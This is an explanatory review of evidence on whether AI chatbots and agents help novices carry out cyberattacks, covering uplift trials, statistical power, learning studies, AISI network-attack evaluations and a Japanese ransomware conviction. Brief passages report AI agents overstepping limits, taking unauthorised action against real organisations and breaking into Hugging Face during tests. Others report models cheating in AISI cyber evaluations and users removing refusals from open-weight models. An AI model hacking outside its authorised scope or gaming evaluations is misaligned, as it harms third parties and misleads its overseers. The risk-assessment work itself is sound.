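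Motivation is also hard to study because participants know whether they have a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial don't know whether they have the drug or a placebo. People in the control group may lose heart when they learn that others have more help, and if they give up early, the trial will overstate how much the chatbot helps. This could explain some of RAND's onboarding uplift.

Outside a trial, however, a chatbot might change a person's motivation. A patient and encouraging chatbot might keep a would-be attacker trying all evening who would otherwise have given up after ten minutes. RAND's participants had already agreed to try, so the trial can't show how strong this effect would be at home.

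### Counting steps with model-written code

In a study listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Che and colleagues avoided the floor effect by choosing easier tasks and counting partial progress. They used eight tasks that a script kiddie might realistically attempt with few resources, and experts checked that each task's steps were feasible. The tasks came from five of the fourteen categories in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The team also tested ten models from four families on the tasks, and most wrote functionally complete code and rarely refused.

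In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with code written by mid-2025 models and others with only the internet.

On average, novices got 0.88 steps further with the code than with the internet alone. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 1.71, which means the data fit reasonably well with a true gain of anywhere from about one extra step in every six attempts to 17 in every ten. Because the whole interval lies above zero, the gain is statistically significant. Nearly everyone might have got about one step further, or a few people might have gone from the beginning of a task to the end while the rest gained nothing. The second possibility would be more worrying, because an attack that stops one step later has usually still failed.

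The second measure, the common-language effect size, depends only on which of two people got further, not on how many steps separate them. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person from the code group did better than a randomly chosen person from the internet group, so 0.5 means that the two groups are level. Che and colleagues calculated an effect for each of the eight tasks and combined them into an overall figure of 0.59, which means the person from the code group would do better in about 59 of 100 such pairs. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would be a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, which researchers usually regard as fairly small. The 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 0.72, which includes 0.5, so the result is not statistically significant.

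The two results are compatible. The second analysis had only eight tasks, and the 101 attempts come to about 13 per task, or six or seven in each group, so any single task's effect is very uncertain. Che and colleagues also think that eight tasks gave this analysis too little statistical power. The analysis still raises a fair doubt about whether the gain would carry over to other tasks, because an effect that varies a lot between tasks is hard to generalise from eight of them.

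The code group completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each group were equally likely to do better on any task, the code group would do better on seven or more about 3.5% of the time. An equally lopsided result in favour of the internet group should also count, which doubles the figure to 7%. This calculation treats the tasks as independent, but the same people took part in several of them, so a few able novices who happened to have the code could have affected the result of more than one task.

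Together, these results make a small real gain more likely than no gain. Its cause is less clear, because some participants received code, while Meta's and RAND's participants could question a chatbot. Someone who receives working code doesn't have to know what to ask for or deal with refusals and long explanations, but the chatbot users could describe an error and ask what had gone wrong.

### Whether the weakest gain most

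In all three studies, less skilled people seemed to gain more. Meta's non-experts improved while its experts did not, and RAND's estimated effects on both completion and speed were larger for novices than for technical participants. In Che and colleagues' study, some novices completed tasks both with and without a chatbot. With it, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Researchers call this pattern skill-levelling, and Aguirre and colleagues note that studies in other fields have found it too.

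Regression to the mean may explain part of the 47%. People who do badly on one task have probably had some bad luck as well as low ability, so they tend to do better on the next task whatever help they get. If Che and colleagues ranked people by how they did without the code, the lowest scorers would have moved up somewhat anyway, and the highest would have slipped back. People who already do well also have less room to improve, which could shrink the measured gain for experts in any of these studies.

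A competition run by Hack The Box suggests the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the company's comparison of 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, over three days and 36 challenges. Experienced teams were much more productive with AI, but less skilled teams had weaker results. They may have been unable to tell when an agent was on the wrong track, as with the false answers in 2023. However, the teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Weaker teams might have turned to it because they were struggling, in which case AI would look harmful even if it helped them. The competitors also worked in teams and used agents, so the result is weak evidence about a beginner working alone with a chatbot.

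The larger gains for novices are thus plausible, but nobody has yet firmly established them. The expert estimates that Murray and colleagues collected showed no consistent advantage for the least skilled either.

### The designs side by side

It is tempting to combine the three results into one figure for how much AI helps beginners, but they measure different things.

| | Wan and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues | Che and colleagues |
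|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts | 157 people, novices and technical participants | 38 novices, 101 attempts |
| AI help | Llama 3 405B as a chatbot | 2025 chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Code written by mid-2025 models |
| Comparison | The same people, with search engines | Other people, without AI | Internet only |
| Order or assignment | Without the model first, then with it | Random assignment to one condition | Some people worked in both settings |
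| Task | One practice system per session, in four phases | Three full attack chains | Eight short tasks, in steps |
| Result for novices | 22% more phases; none finished | 18 points higher completion on the easiest chain | 0.88 more steps; second analysis 0.59 |
| Statistically significant? | No | Mostly not | First analysis yes, second no |
| Main weakness | Practice and the model's effect are mixed up | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | Few attempts per task |

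The studies also report their results in different units. A phase in Meta's test might contain several of Che and colleagues' steps, and 18 percentage points can't be converted into either. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists standard task libraries and evaluation set-ups that track versions among the solutions researchers are starting to adopt. If teams used the same tasks, they could pool their participants. They could also rerun a trial when a new model came out and know that the model was what had changed. At present, a difference between the 2024 and 2026 studies could come from better models, easier tasks, more time or less technical participants.

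In all three studies, the estimated effect of a chatbot on novices' performance is positive, but too small to suggest that a chatbot turns a beginner into a capable attacker. This agreement is only modest evidence that chatbots help, especially since practice may explain Meta's gain. Still, if chatbots made no difference, there would be no particular reason to expect all three estimates to be positive.

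### How many people a trial needs

The sizes of these studies explain much of the uncertainty. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting that they will miss a real effect one time in five. For a comparison of two success rates, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed:

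people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the success rate without the chatbot and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on the chance of a false positive when there is no effect, and the 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance alone.

If 10% of novices completed an attack chain unaided (an illustrative figure, not RAND's), an 18-point gain would raise the rate to 28%. The bracketed terms in the formula then add up to 0.09 + 0.2016 = 0.2916, and the squared difference is 0.0324. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.2916 ÷ 0.0324, or just under 71 people per group, so the trial would need about 142 novices in total.

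Many of the 157 participants in RAND's trial were not novices. If half were novices, there would have been about 39 with AI and 39 without. On the same assumptions, a trial of that size would have about a 55% chance of detecting an 18-point gain. That chance also depends on how often novices succeed unaided. If 30% succeeded alone and 48% with a chatbot, random variation would play a larger part, and the trial would need 112 people per group. With 39 per group, it would have about a 38% chance of detecting the gain.

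Showing that novices gain more than technical people is even harder, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. Suppose again that a chatbot raises novices' success rate from 10% to 28%, and that it raises technical participants' rate from 30% to 35%. Detecting the 13-point difference between those gains with 80% power would take about 340 people in each of four groups, more than eight times as many in total as RAND recruited. Aguirre and colleagues were right to describe their evidence for skill-levelling as limited.

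### What "not significant" means

A non-significant result doesn't rule out a real gain, and how much it should lower belief in one depends on the trial's power. If someone thinks a chatbot is equally likely to give novices an 18-point gain or no gain, and a trial with 55% power returns a non-significant result, their estimate of the chance of a real gain should fall from 50% to about 32%. That result would occur 45% of the time if the gain were real and 95% of the time if it weren't, and 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.95) is about 0.32. With 80% power, the estimate would fall to about 17%.

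If a trial had 39 people per group and success rates of 30% without the chatbot and 48% with it (again, invented numbers), the best single estimate of the gain would be 18 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +39 points. That range includes no effect, but it also includes a chatbot that more than doubles the number of beginners who succeed. Reporting that the trial found "no uplift" would leave out both the 18-point estimate and the possibility of a much larger effect.

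A positive estimate from a small trial is not always a real effect that a bigger trial would confirm. Small trials often produce large estimates in either direction by chance, and people tend to remember the striking ones. For example, an 18-point gain on the easiest of three chains could shrink to 5 points with ten times as many participants.

To show that a chatbot adds little, researchers would have to decide beforehand what size of gain would be too small to matter, then run a trial large enough to rule out anything bigger. None of the three studies can rule out a modest gain. Such a gain could still matter because many people use chatbots. If a chatbot raised the success rate from 10% to 15%, detecting the change would take about 680 people per group, and a trial the size of RAND's would nearly always miss it. Among 10,000 beginners who each made one attempt, the same 5-point increase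 would mean 500 more successful attacks.

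## Whether chatbot explanations make beginners understand security better

Someone can finish a task with a chatbot's help without learning anything from it. The trials counted completed phases, chains and steps, so they don't show whether participants understood security better afterwards. Understanding matters because a person who knows why one program fails can recognise the same mistake in another. Someone who has only followed instructions may get stuck as soon as they stop working.

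An explanation teaches someone to attack only if it is correct and the reader understands and then uses it. Most studies cover only some of these conditions.

### How accurate the text is

On factual questions, models do better than most professionals. *Human Experts Can't Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition* compared 39 models with 279 attendees of RSAC's large security conference in 2025, using multiple-choice questions drawn from a pool of 625. The attendees got about a third of their answers wrong, and only three models did worse, two of them tiny and the third from the first Llama generation. The attendees were volunteers playing a game and answered about nine questions each, so they may not have tried very hard. Multiple choice also suits models. RSAC notes that their accuracy drops substantially when they answer the same questions in their own words, as a chatbot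 does for a beginner.

Explanations of particular flaws vary more in quality, partly because some tasks are harder than others. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), four security trainers rated a model's explanations of warnings from a scanning program. They judged 90% of them accurate and found nothing invented, though they thought beginners needed more general explanations. The scanner had already found the flaws in that study. When models had to decide for themselves whether code was vulnerable, *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 30.3% of the correct verdicts rested on invented or causally wrong reasoning. A learner who believed such reasoning would be right about whether that program was vulnerable but could misjudge other programs by applying it to them.

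Newer models seem to make fewer of these errors. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), human graders gave Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations an average of 1.94 out of 2. GPT-5 Mini averaged 1.85 and scored zero for correctness about 6% of the time. Both are small, cheap models, so leading models probably do better.

The remaining errors may not be random. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models and found that they repeated the same misconceptions. A beginner who asked again to check an answer might therefore get the same mistake twice.

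### Better answers with a model at hand

People with access to a model can give better answers without understanding more, because they can copy the model's answers. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave defensive tasks to two focus groups of master's students with a security background. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any model. In the unaided group, 18% recognised one legitimate message as harmless, compared with 88% of the group with a model.

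The advantage was less reliable on hard tasks. When the students matched four defences to four kinds of threat, everyone with a model gave the same answer for two of the defences, while the unaided students disagreed about all four. If the model is wrong, everyone who trusts it makes the same mistake. On another hard question, several students with a model chose the wrong defence.

Pekaric and colleagues suggest that psychologically resilient people are better at avoiding over-reliance, because resilience and accuracy were strongly correlated in the group with a model. This is weak evidence because the group had only ten people, whose resilience scores had a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30. The researchers don't describe random assignment. They also didn't test the students again without the model, so their results measure the quality of assisted answers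 and provide little evidence of what anyone learned.

### Novices who read compiled programs

A study of reverse engineering has the most encouraging result for beginners. Companies usually distribute software in compiled form, which computers can run but people can barely read. Reverse engineers work out what such a program does, to find flaws or to study malicious software. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues asked 24 self-described novices and 24 experts to reverse engineer two practice programs of similar difficulty.

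Each person had a model's help with one of two programs, chosen at random. They could read the programs but not run them. The model could summarise a piece of code, suggest names for its parts, look for flaws or answer typed questions. The sessions took place in 2024 and 2025 with models available then, and people who had no preference got GPT-4o.

Participants then wrote down how the program worked and how someone could get at a hidden piece of text. Two graders scored each write-up from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98% of the points. The main measure also took account of time:

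understanding rate = score ÷ minutes spent

Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without a model and 0.07 with one, a rise of about 98% based on the unrounded figures. The experts averaged about 0.08 and did not improve significantly with the model. With the model, the novices' rate was no longer significantly different from the experts'.

This is a large gain, but the measure combines how much people understood with how fast they worked. Novices averaged 3.1 points over their two sessions. If the gain came entirely from higher scores, they would have scored about 2.1 points without the model and 4.2 with it, and 4.2 is only about half of the available points.

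Some of those points may also reflect copying. Participants could earn three of the eight points on one program, and two on the other, by naming the standard algorithms it contained. The model named such functions accurately 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. A novice could have earned the point by repeating the model's answer, without knowing how the algorithm worked.

Novices also differed widely from one another. Five of the ten people who did best with a model were novices, as were nine of the ten who did worst. The top ten averaged 0.17 points a minute and the bottom ten 0.02. If the five novices at the top were typical of the top ten, they accounted for about half of the novices' combined rate. So a model can apparently make some novices very quick while others still understand almost nothing.

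The novices had two years of reverse-engineering experience on average, and the researchers had looked for people who had already used models for this work. The result is therefore good evidence about people with some experience, but weaker evidence about people with no training.

### False leads and useful habits

Basque and colleagues found at least one misunderstanding in 20 of the 96 write-ups, ten by people with a model and ten by people without. Only three of the 20 described a flaw that the model had invented. Those three people spent more than three times as long as average on the code in question. EURECOM, one of the three institutions behind the study, says in its summary that model suggestions sent people after false leads in about 20% of sessions, but the paper's own count doesn't support a figure that high.

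Asking the model to find flaws was the least helpful way to use it. People who did this more often tended to score lower, although people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask. Models have since become much better at finding flaws, so this result may become outdated before the others.

Nine of the top ten performers asked all their questions about a piece of code the first time they looked at it. People who named more parts of the program themselves also tended to understand it better, but names supplied by the model were not linked to better understanding. The researchers think that choosing a name forces people to commit to an idea of what the code does. If the model chooses the names, people might save effort but learn less.

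### Students on a security course

*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) studied people closer to real beginners. It followed 309 students in a university course who could question a GPT-4o tutor while they worked on capture-the-flag challenges in spring 2025. Of those in the survey, 77% said they had started with little or no knowledge of security. The students sent 142,526 messages, only 3.5% of which asked outright for a solution.

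In longer conversations, some students mostly pasted in their code and errors and waited for a diagnosis, while others asked specific questions. The completion rate was 87.5% for the first approach and 90.7% for the second. The gap grew from less than one percentage point in the first part of the course to 14.3 points in the hardest part, but it wasn't statistically significant in any single part. The gap may exist simply because better students ask better questions. As Tompkins and colleagues acknowledge, completing a challenge doesn't prove that a student learned from it, and the study had no comparison group without the tutor.

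The students' own accounts are more informative. They often praised the tutor for pointing them in the right direction, but 57% stopped using it or used it less as the course went on, most often because it was bad at harder challenges. Similarly, RAND found that its chatbots helped novices mostly with the first questions in a chain. GPT-4o was not the best model available by then, and one student reported switching to OpenAI's newer o3.

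In an Austrian case study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one computer science student over almost a year of capture-the-flag challenges with an agent framework called CAI. The student had never tried hacking and at first didn't know where to start. CAI laid out possible approaches, suggested tools and put the work in order, which made the challenges less overwhelming.

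The student solved four of five challenges from a national competition. One took seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8 hours for the competitors who answered a survey, and the fifth remained unsolved after ten hours and 20 attempts. The student later reported being able to do beginner tasks alone. Nobody tested this, and the solved challenges don't show whether it is true because CAI carried out some of the steps itself.

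The student was also one of the paper's two authors and had about six years of experience in systems work. Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, provided early access and support but no money. The account of how an agent can help a technical person get started is believable, but we can't tell from one person how common the experience is.

### What people keep when the model is gone

A better test of learning is how well people perform without the model after using it. Researchers have run such tests in programming, arithmetic and essay writing, but none of the experiments below involved security.

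Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools with or without GPT-4o. After two short tasks, everyone took a quiz without AI. The work was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, and Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them alone.

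Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the model. Seven participants who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Four who let the model write all the code averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the keenest learners may have been the ones who asked about concepts.

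Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller loss in a larger sample. In one experiment, 585 people practised fractions with or without GPT-5 and then worked alone. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. Among the AI users, those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. An earlier version of the experiment found a bigger gap, with 57% solved after practice with AI and 74% after practice without it, but its screening had probably removed weak participants mainly from the group without AI.

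In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a positive overall effect. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, and those with AI did better on a test they took without it. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials. A smaller gain remained a week later. It lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them.

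AI may help people learn when it saves them work that wasn't teaching them much, which would explain both results. The essay students spent less time writing and more time reading about the topic. The programmers missed out on fixing errors, which was a large part of what they needed to learn. Learning security is probably more like learning to program, because much of the skill is working out why something failed.

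Performance with AI can also be a poor measure of learning. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask AI for help. Predictions based on the assisted puzzles overestimated how well people who had asked for help would do alone. The novices' 98% gain in reverse engineering also came from assisted work, so some of it might disappear without the model.

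It is less clear whether AI erodes existing skills. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that experienced doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of bowel examinations before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients before and after the change differed. Such a loss would matter more to security staff than to beginners, because beginners have little skill to lose.

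### Acting without understanding

None of these studies followed the same beginners from an explanation to an unaided test and then to an attack. Success in the attack may not depend on how well they do on the test. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, yet the AI group understood less. Weaker understanding is bad for an employer who wants skilled programmers, but an attacker may care only about finishing the task.

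The evidence on learning is therefore only somewhat reassuring for defenders. It supports Kucharavy and colleagues' worry that easy help could hold beginners back, at least those who mostly ask for answers. A person who wants a quick ransom has little reason to ask about concepts instead. Poor debugging skills would limit what such a person could do with a chatbot, but would matter much less with an agent that corrects its own mistakes.

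## Tests in which an AI agent does the work

A beginner who uses an agent doesn't have to understand the attack, but still has to install the agent, give it a target and notice when it stops working. Researchers can test the agent without recruiting beginners, but such a test doesn't show how much skill those tasks take.

### RAND's retest

For the June 2026 retest, Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic sells to the public, with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent needed less than an hour for each challenge from RAND's human trial, in which people had eight hours and access to a chatbot. Model usage for all the challenges cost less than $20.

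However, the agent also ran on a newer model than the trial's chatbots. The newest of those dated from August 2025, while the retest reflects what models could do in April 2026. People using Opus 4.6 as an ordinary chatbot might also have beaten the trial's participants. To separate the effect of the newer model from that of the agent's ability to act, researchers would have to give some beginners the new model as a chatbot and others the same model as an agent.

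The retest also included no beginners. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves. They knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could tell when a process had hung. A beginner might stop a run that was about to succeed, or keep waiting for one that had crashed. In the Hack The Box competition, less skilled teams that used agents did worse than less skilled teams that didn't. The retest is strong evidence that the agent could do the work without expert prompts, but it doesn't show what share of beginners would get the same result.

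A trial comparing novices who use a chatbot with novices who use an agent could be quite small, because large effects are easy to detect. For example, if 10% finished an attack chain with a chatbot and 80% with an agent (both figures are invented), the earlier sample-size formula would give 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.49, or about four people per group. The approximation is poor for groups that small, but 20 people in each would be plenty.

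Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. They warn that agents could do the same to real organisations that have only partly cleaned up after a break-in. This also skews test results, because a challenge looks easier than it is when a model starts from an earlier model's progress.

### From single tasks to a whole network

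The AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned RAND's human trial, has been testing models since 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sorted security tasks by the experience a person would need. In late 2023 the best models succeeded at less than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which call for under a year's experience. By late 2025 they succeeded at about half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which usually call for more than ten years' experience.

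The models did much worse when they had to carry out an attack in several stages. AISI built a practice network, or cyber range, with nine hidden pieces of text to find, and published results for the first three. Models increasingly found the first, which was the easiest, but rarely found the second or third, even though an early failure didn't count against later stages.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research by an international group of experts, similarly found that agents could help at many stages of an attack but couldn't reliably complete long attacks without people, according to TechInformed. The agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The review also said that nobody had reported an attack carried out by AI from start to finish without human help.

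This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase an agent's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps. An agent that gets through each step 90% of the time, counting retries, completes about 3% of its runs. At 96% per step it completes 27%, and at 98% it completes 52%.

AISI's next practice network, The Last Ones, had 32 steps. It imitated a small, weakly defended company, and AISI had deliberately left a route for models to find. According to *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*, a summary of the results, a human expert would need about 14 hours. AISI tested seven models released before March 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed more than half of the steps, at a cost of about £65 per run. RAND's agent used the same model to solve every challenge from the human trial, so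 those challenges were probably much easier than attacking a whole company.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts according to gentic.news and 3 of 10 according to the later *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it had also solved a second practice network, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

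Ten attempts are too few to rank these models, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But no publicly released model had finished the network before April, so the change over a few months was clearly real.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human expert would need. In December 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By mid-2026, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, its estimate of the doubling time was roughly five months, which would be about 5.3-fold growth a year.

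These scores depend partly on the conditions of the test. AISI found that agents solved harder tasks when it let them use more computing power, which a beginner can buy without learning anything. But AISI's staff are good at getting the most out of a model. In one experiment they spent two weeks improving an agent's instructions and tools, and its score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A beginner probably couldn't do the same. In July 2026 AISI also reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may overstate the models' skill.

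### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest network so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The work took five months, and AISI expected the network to remain difficult for much longer than it did.

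AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, without human help.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. The "five hours" in news headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long. Twelve successes out of twelve are much more informative than three out of ten, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in 20.

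Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks. Script kiddies with an agent that can do this would depend much less on other people's tools.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a mistake in AISI's network setup also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, although they had no login details. This put them in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold, so the result is weaker evidence about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

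Other features of the test may have made it harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer places to search but also fewer ways in. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that solves a network may be capable of more. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a bigger budget or different prompts.

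*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra solved all of Irregular's short network-attack challenges and could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but it had no success against fully hardened targets. Irregular's toughest targets may have been harder than Zero Energy, or the foothold may have made the difference. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on the same short challenges but never solved Zero Energy, so a high score on them is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can finish a long attack.

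The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it. As quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of official security standards. The second judgement is probably more relevant here, because a beginner has no particular reason to choose a well-defended victim.

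### When somebody is watching

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. The test therefore can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a working network.

A security team would also make an attacker's speed much more important. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the team has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour. The chance of remaining unnoticed is then:

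0.9 ^ (hours the attack takes)

For GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours, this comes to about 20%. For its fastest run it is 57%, and for GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours it is 1%. The two models were equally successful on the unwatched network, but a security team would have stopped the slower one more often. An agent in a real attack might also act more cautiously to avoid notice, which would take longer but make each hour less risky.

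Current models seem relatively weak at evading detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's challenges testing this skill, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although the newer model was better at finding and exploiting flaws. The NCSC likewise expects that defenders could detect attacks by the latest models, but this helps only if someone responds in time.

Sperisen and colleagues concluded that future tests need active defenders, partly because agents are close to solving everything in the simpler tests. Tests with defenders cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Tests of attack alone also leave out the fact that defenders can use AI.

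The lack of a security team on a practice network makes a test less realistic for a bank than for a small victim, such as a dental office whose only administrator comes in on Thursdays. An intruder who broke into that office's network on a Friday could work for days without anyone noticing.

### Safeguards and real targets

AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A long attack involves many requests, and one refusal could stop a beginner who can't do the refused step alone. OpenAI also reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users.

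RAND's retest is better evidence of what the public can do, because the researchers used a product anyone could buy. But they attacked practice systems, and a model may refuse to do that less often than it would refuse to attack a stranger's computer.

Safeguards are also less of an obstacle with open-weight models, because users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. In mid-2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC expects open models to roughly match the Astra models' cyber capability during 2027. Beginners might then be able to use an agent that capable without safeguards, if they can get enough computing power to run it.

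Agents have also attacked real systems since the International AI Safety Report 2026 came out. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. SiliconANGLE called this one of the first publicly documented cases of an autonomous AI system attacking an outside target. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

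AISI also had an incident, in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test. These cases are strong evidence that agents can succeed outside artificial networks. But they don't show what a beginner could do, because specialists had set up the agents and, in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had left out the filters it applies to its public products.

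### What remains for the attacker

These tests end when the agent reaches its goal, but a criminal would still have work to do. The testers also choose the network, whereas a criminal has to find a victim who is vulnerable and worth attacking. Being able to choose victims could make real attacks easier than the tests, since an attacker can try many organisations and needs only a few to have weak defences. Attacking even a network like Zero Energy, at a median cost of $168, would be cheap compared with a ransom of several thousand pounds.

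To collect the ransom, someone who had locked the dental practice's files would have to persuade the dentist to pay, receive the money and convert it into a form they could spend, all without the police tracing it to them. None of these tests measures whether an agent can do this for a beginner, or whether a beginner would know which mistakes to avoid. An agent can also increase the risk of getting caught by keeping a record of its work, as happened to the attacker who broke into 14 companies.

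## Criminal cases, misuse reports and attack counts

Criminal cases involve real attackers and victims, but they are few and cover only people the police caught. In each case it matters what the person could already do, what the model supplied, what harm followed and whether a court tested the account.

### Ransomware from several chatbots

In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, of creating a computer virus with generative AI. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) reports that this was Japan's first conviction for a crime involving the technology.

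Hayashi comes closest to a true novice of anyone in these cases. He was unemployed and, as the security firm Trend Micro (2024) noted in *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察*, had never worked in IT. La Nación (2024), citing the Japan Times, adds that he had no programming experience. In March 2023 he combined material from several AI systems into a program designed to lock a victim's files and demand cryptocurrency. He told police, "I thought I could do anything if I asked AI", according to The Japan News' *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems*. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*, citing Kyodo News, reports that he said the work took him less than six hours.

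Hayashi reportedly never used the program, and police knew of no damage. They found it more or less by accident, on a computer they had seized after arresting him on suspicion of fraud involving a phone SIM card. Prosecutors asked for four years in prison, but the judge gave him three, suspended for four years because he had confessed and shown remorse.

The conviction establishes that Hayashi made the program and used AI to do it. Making it was the offence, so the court didn't have to decide whether it would have got past a real victim's defences, or whether he could have made it without AI. He had also completed only one part of an attack. To hold a dental practice to ransom, he would still have had to get into its network, reach the patient files and collect the money.

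Trend Micro calls the case symbolic because someone with no IT background had produced malicious software. But the firm also notes that criminals were already selling ransomware services to customers without advanced skills. Chatbots may therefore have given Hayashi a cheaper way to get something he could have bought.

### Teenagers who could already program

The suspects in the next three cases, also in Japan, were between 14 and 18 when police arrested them, but most were not beginners.

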